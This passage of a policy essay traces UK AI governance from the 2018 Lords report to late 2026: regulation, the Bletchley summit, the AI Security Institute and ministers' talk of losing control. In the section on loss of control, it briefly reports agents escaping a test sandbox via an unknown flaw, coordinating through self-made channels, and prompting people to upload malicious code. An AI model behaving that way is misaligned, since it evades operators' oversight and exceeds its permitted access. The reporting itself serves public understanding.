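Both men were far blunter than Bostrom had been in 2017, when he spent an hour with the Lords committee without mentioning extinction. Their task was probably easier, because the MPs were asking how to govern AI, with no ten-year limit, and a general-purpose program had just become famous. In an interim report that August, the committee listed twelve challenges for governing AI, with the existential one last. It also asked for an AI bill in the King's Speech, the annual statement of a government's plans for new laws, but the speech that November did not include one.

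### Regulation by existing bodies

In 2018 the Lords committee thought each sector's existing regulators were "best placed" to consider any rules AI might need. Ministers took much the same view in a March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. They asked existing regulators to apply five principles, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to challenge decisions. They proposed no new regulator and, at first, no new legal duties. They mentioned existential risk from AGI as an example of a danger with high impact but low probability.

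Regulating AI by sector works best when each system has one use. A medical regulator, for example, can check a program that reads scans. But a company training a general-purpose model belongs to no sector, and its model might do harm inside the company before any hospital or bank buys it. The Lords committee could overlook this problem because it considered only narrow AI, a justification ministers no longer had by 2023.

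In February 2024, ministers accepted that every country would eventually need legislation on AI, once people understood the risks better. Labour won the general election in July, and its first King's Speech promised to look for suitable legislation on developers of the most powerful models, but no bill followed. In January 2026 the junior minister Baroness Lloyd repeated the committee's phrase from nearly eight years earlier, telling peers that most AI systems were regulated "at the point of use" by existing regulators who were "best placed to understand the risks" (Hansard, 2026).

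The government's position became harder to follow in the autumn of 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, got into computer systems they were not supposed to reach. On 4 September, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security. On 23 September, the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, wrote to the chair of a Commons committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration (Narayan, 2026).

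At the Labour Party conference, however, Narayan argued that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a leading language model there. He therefore saw no need to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, quoted a lawyer, John Buyers, who thought the minister was overstating the law. Copyright owners may sue a developer who trains a model on unlicensed material, but a developer who buys licences can go ahead. A shortage of electricity is not a ban either, and neither obstacle would keep out a superintelligent system built abroad.

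On 12 October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", in a speech that the government published as *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). He was referring to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before the Lords and deals with essential services such as hospitals and water. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers would consider using the bill and the rules around it to protect these services from loss of control, and to have near misses reported. Narayan also advised AI companies, which had no legal duty to comply, that "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system."

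The government then proposed a new clause for the bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objected that it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests of their models and punish those that refused. She also complained that Parliament would have hardly any time to examine it. By her account, the bill would cover a developer as a critical supplier to a customer such as an energy company or a data centre, so even on her broad reading the clause would fall short of requiring a general licence to build advanced AI.

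The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wanted much more. *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, states that Britain "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance". Frontier AI usually means the most capable models of the day. The committee identified ten gaps, including that the state has no legal right to examine a model, that reporting incidents is not compulsory, and that there is no power to halt a model's release. It also proposed a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. In 2018 the Lords committee had noticed that few witnesses could say what regulation they wanted, but by 2026 this was no longer a problem.

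On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), called for developers to let independent researchers examine advanced models before release, as aircraft and drug makers must submit to safety checks. The next day the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls to make independent testing compulsory. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he argued that American and Chinese companies do most of the advanced work, so a British law could do little to slow it and might cost the country access to their models.

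Reynolds had a point about the pace of development, which Britain cannot control. His point about access is harder to judge. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which grew out of Allan Dafoe's programme at FHI. The research found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union, which has a general AI law. If that law explained the whole difference, it would have affected about four releases in every hundred. That is a drawback, but it looks bearable unless the affected releases are the ones a country most needs.

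### From a London summit to Bletchley Park

In 2018 the committee asked for a global AI summit in London by the end of 2019, and ministers did not say whether they would hold one. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, held a summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Representatives of 28 countries, including the United States and China, and of the European Union took part.

The committee wanted its proposed summit to agree a common framework for the ethical development and use of AI in general, whereas Sunak's summit was about the safety of frontier AI and included a discussion of loss of control. The governments at Sunak's summit declared that frontier models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and mentioned "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Neither phrase was in the committee's 2018 report, though FHI and CSER would have welcomed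 either.

The committee had also wanted to admit all interested countries, along with companies, academics and campaigners, but Sunak invited far fewer participants. More than a hundred campaigners, trade unions and academics signed a letter calling the summit a missed opportunity, partly because it neglected the harm AI was already causing. A small meeting has advantages for preventing a dangerous race, because the countries and companies most likely to take part in one have to attend, but it is a poor way to settle what the rest of the world considers ethical.

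The Bletchley summit produced promises but no binding rules. Leading companies agreed to let governments test their models, and the participating countries commissioned a scientific report on AI safety, whose second edition came out in February 2026. Later summits focused less on safety. In Paris in February 2025, about sixty countries signed a declaration on AI, but Britain refused, partly because the declaration contained too little on national security.

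The plan that most resembles the 2018 proposal is more recent. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Andy Burnham, the prime minister, wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims for it:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
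2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is "a force for good, not harm".

The last of these is close to the committee's first principle, that AI should serve the common good. The first of them briefly describes the control problem, which the committee left out. As in 2018, Britain would be trying to lead on rules for a technology that other countries mostly build, but this time it would chair the G20 and have its own institute to advise on standards.

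### The AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute began as a taskforce on the large general-purpose models behind programs such as ChatGPT. Sunak's government announced £100 million for the taskforce in April 2023. The investor Ian Hogarth became its chairman in June, and ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. It became the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit. Narayan told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that the AI Security Institute grew out of commitments made at Bletchley, though the taskforce predates the summit.

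By the autumn of 2026 the institute had more than 100 technical specialists. They test whether AI models can help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, how well the models can attack computers, and whether safeguards against misuse hold up. They also look for abilities that would help a model escape human control. Lord Leong, the government spokesman, named two of these in the Lords in February 2026, the ability to copy itself without help and the ability to deceive people (Hansard, 2026).

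One of the institute's measurements fills a gap that the Lords committee heard about at Cambridge in 2017, when researchers said there were no good benchmarks for the progress of AI. The institute gives models computer security tasks of different lengths, judged by how long a human expert would need, and finds the longest that the models can reliably complete. In results published in May 2026, that length had doubled every five months since late 2024. If a model can manage a task of *T* hours now, then after *m* months at this rate its successors can manage

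*T* × 2<sup>*m*/5</sup>

hours. A one-hour limit would become about five hours after a year and 28 hours after two. The newest models were improving faster still. Security tasks are only one kind of work, and the trend may not hold for others, but a government waiting for advanced AI to come closer now has some means of telling how fast it is coming.

The 2018 report did not recommend a body like the institute. The committee put its hopes in the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which was to advise on the use of data and AI and had no role in testing models for dangerous abilities. The centres had come closer in 2016, when Huw Price asked MPs for a standing body with a long-term focus and Owen Cotton-Barratt said the government could help by paying for research on alignment. Leong told peers in a debate on 8 January 2026 that the institute's Alignment Project now distributes £15 million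 for such research (Hansard, 2026). In 2020 Shahar Avin and colleagues at CSER asked the government to fund auditing so that people outside the companies could hold developers to account.

At the 2018 meeting in Parliament, Avin had also suggested that governments would find computer hardware easier to regulate than algorithms. In October 2026 Narayan took a modest step in the same direction, saying that Britain would explore how its expertise in hardware could help to verify developers' claims about their systems (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

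In February 2025 ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Bias had been one of the Lords committee's main concerns. The government's best-known AI body therefore works mostly on dangers the committee mentioned briefly or not at all, and leaves some of the committee's priorities to others.

The institute's main weakness is that it has no legal powers. Companies let it test their models voluntarily, and the Commons business committee warned that this does not guarantee access before release, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. Narayan said in October that the government had spent weeks working with companies and the American government to keep the institute's access to the most powerful models before release. Metreweli pointed out that the institute gets £80 million a year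 while the world spends more than £2 trillion on AI. However, testing AI requires far less money than building it.

### What ministers say about losing control

In 2018 the government responded to the Lords committee without mentioning AGI, superintelligence or catastrophe. Its language has since changed a great deal, and much of the change came within a year.

| Date | Speaker or department | Wording | Source |
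|---|---|---|---|
| 17 December 2025 | Baroness Lloyd | The institute studies "the potential for loss of control presented by autonomous systems" | Lloyd |
| 8 January 2026 | Lord Leong | "The true danger is not overthinking this now; it is failing to think enough" | Hansard |
| 3 February 2026 | Lord Leong | "Some experts believe that AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030" | Hansard |
| 7 September 2026 | Kanishka Narayan | AI advancing faster than the means to control it "could pose a significant risk to public safety" | Narayan |
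| 12 October 2026 | Kanishka Narayan | "we cross the threshold into the age of super intelligence" | Narayan |
| 12 October 2026 | Cabinet Office | Loss of control is "where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight" | Cabinet Office |
| 30 November 2026 | Andy Burnham | "humans must always retain control over AI systems" | Prime Minister's Office |

By September ministers could cite reports published over the summer by OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute itself of agents that went beyond what their operators intended. One agent used a previously unknown flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another case hundreds of agents set up their own communication channels and coordinated for several days. Some tried to get people to act in the real world, for instance by uploading malicious code. After its own incident, the institute stopped the relevant work, investigated and published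 the results.

Narayan interpreted these incidents cautiously. All of them happened in testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately lowered, and some agents had been told they were in a simulation. He thought ordinary security measures and proper monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them. They were therefore much milder than the loss of control that FHI feared. But machines did do things nobody had asked for in order to finish a task. Bostrom's argument starts from this kind of behaviour, and he had no examples of it to show the Lords in 2017.

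Burnham went further in November. After talking to the institute and to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, he warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, and called this "a dangerous tipping point". Good had described much the same process in 1965. Burnham asked the institute to publish its briefing letter to him, so his warning did not rest only on the word of AI companies. He also set up and chaired a Cabinet committee on AI, which ministers had refused to create when peers asked for one in 2020.

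The new language is sometimes inconsistent. Narayan said that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence, then announced the age of superintelligence within weeks. The government has also been quicker to describe the danger than to take powers to control it. Burnham insisted that humans must always keep control, but six days later Reynolds ruled out compulsory tests of their ability to do so.

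Later policy is closer to the centres' evidence than to the 2018 report, but this does not prove that the evidence influenced it. The release of ChatGPT would probably have forced ministers to think about general-purpose AI even if the centres had submitted nothing to the Lords. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In May the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and Sunak met all three that month. Politicians who had ignored philosophers found the companies harder to ignore. The incidents of 2026 followed. The centres may still have had an indirect influence, since the Future of Life Institute, their partner in the 2016 evidence, organised the open letter, and Jade Leung, the AI Security Institute's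 chief technology officer, had earlier worked on AI governance at FHI. None of these links between people and ideas involves the 2017 submissions.

### The Lords think again

The House of Lords was slower than the government to change its mind. In February 2024, three months after the Bletchley summit, its Communications and Digital Committee published a report on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. The committee thought the government was focusing too much on a narrow idea of AI safety and should pay more attention to the opportunities and to more immediate dangers, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and images of child abuse. It thought existential risks were "almost certain" not to materialise within three years and highly likely not to within ten.

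This was close to the "mundane" verdict of 2018, but the committee reached it in a better way. It discussed the danger, gave estimates that others could check, and distinguished catastrophic risk from existential risk. It thought a catastrophe causing thousands of deaths in Britain was unlikely within three years but could not rule it out, and noted the lack of warning signs for a rapid escalation. It also wanted compulsory safety tests for the riskiest models, which Reynolds was still resisting nearly three years later.

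By January 2026 some peers were calling for action on superintelligence. On 8 January Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened a debate by quoting a warning from the head of MI5 about AI systems that might "evade human oversight and control". He wanted Britain to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent anyone from building it on British soil, and push for an international agreement against it. On 29 January the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked ministers for an international moratorium. Both men thanked ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prohibit superintelligence and had the support of more than 100 parliamentarians. Peers choose whether to speak in such debates, so the speakers were not a representative sample of the House.

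Hunt argued that governments had agreed to limit nuclear weapons in the 1980s and to ban chemical weapons in the 1990s, even though relations between them were bad then too. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible while Donald Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko, an independent, thought nobody could enforce one. Lord Markham, for the Conservatives, said that an advanced AI project is much easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme, and that if only the West stopped, North Korea or al-Qaeda might develop the technology first.

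Markham's objection is strong against a halt by one side, but Hunt had not proposed one. How easily a project can be hidden depends on what it needs. Lord Goldsmith, another Conservative, had pointed out on 8 January that the most advanced systems run on scarce chips in very large data centres, which governments can monitor. But if the methods became cheaper, a small group might manage with less hardware, so monitoring might work for some years and then fail.

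Peers also returned to Mary Warnock's inquiry. On 8 January Baroness Harding, a Conservative, said that the AI Security Institute was finding out what models do, and that ethicists, philosophers and social scientists needed to decide what models ought to do. She noted that Warnock had set a 14-day limit on research on human embryos when nobody could keep one alive for more than about two days. That answers the complaint that Warnock dealt only with existing techniques, but nobody has found a limit for a machine's abilities that is as clear as a number of days. Tarassenko backed Harding's idea of a commission, and asked the government to consult on giving the institute legal powers.

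Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the committee of 2017 and 2018, spoke in both January debates. In 2018 he had told the House that his committee was not of the school of Elon Musk. He had since signed an international appeal to prohibit superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely. He described the control problem, which his report had left out, and said no method existed for controlling systems smarter than people.

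He also rejected the sector-by-sector regulation that his committee had favoured, at least for the most advanced systems. "You cannot regulate the use of something more intelligent than the regulator", he said on 29 January. He complained that the government had promised binding rules in July 2024 but produced neither a consultation nor a draft, and that renaming the AI Safety Institute had confused two different ideas. On 8 January he had interrupted Leong to ask whether regulating only the use of AI gave a "free pass" to the companies that develop it. Leong replied that AI has many layers, from infrastructure to models, and that the government was still working out which to regulate.

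Clement-Jones told the House on 29 January that his committee had recommended a Warnock approach eight years earlier and that nobody had followed the advice. This somewhat overstated the committee's recommendation. It had treated the planned Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation only as a possible model for a later regulator, and had recommended nothing similar for superintelligence. He did not mention that the committee's report had called the real risks of AI far more mundane than superintelligent machines. He may have changed his mind as AI improved, which would be a good reason to do so.

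Not everyone had changed their view as he had. Baroness Bennett, a Green peer, thought there was a great deal of hype about AGI and that language models might never reach it. On 3 February, after Leong told the House that some experts expected AI to surpass people by 2030, Lord Ranger replied that most predicted it between 2040 and 2045, "if at all". Cotton-Barratt had given MPs almost the same dates ten years earlier.

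Clement-Jones asked that day when the government would ratify a Council of Europe treaty on AI that Britain had signed in 2024. The treaty would oblige Britain to make sure that AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Hansard records that Leong listed the international bodies Britain was working with but gave no date.
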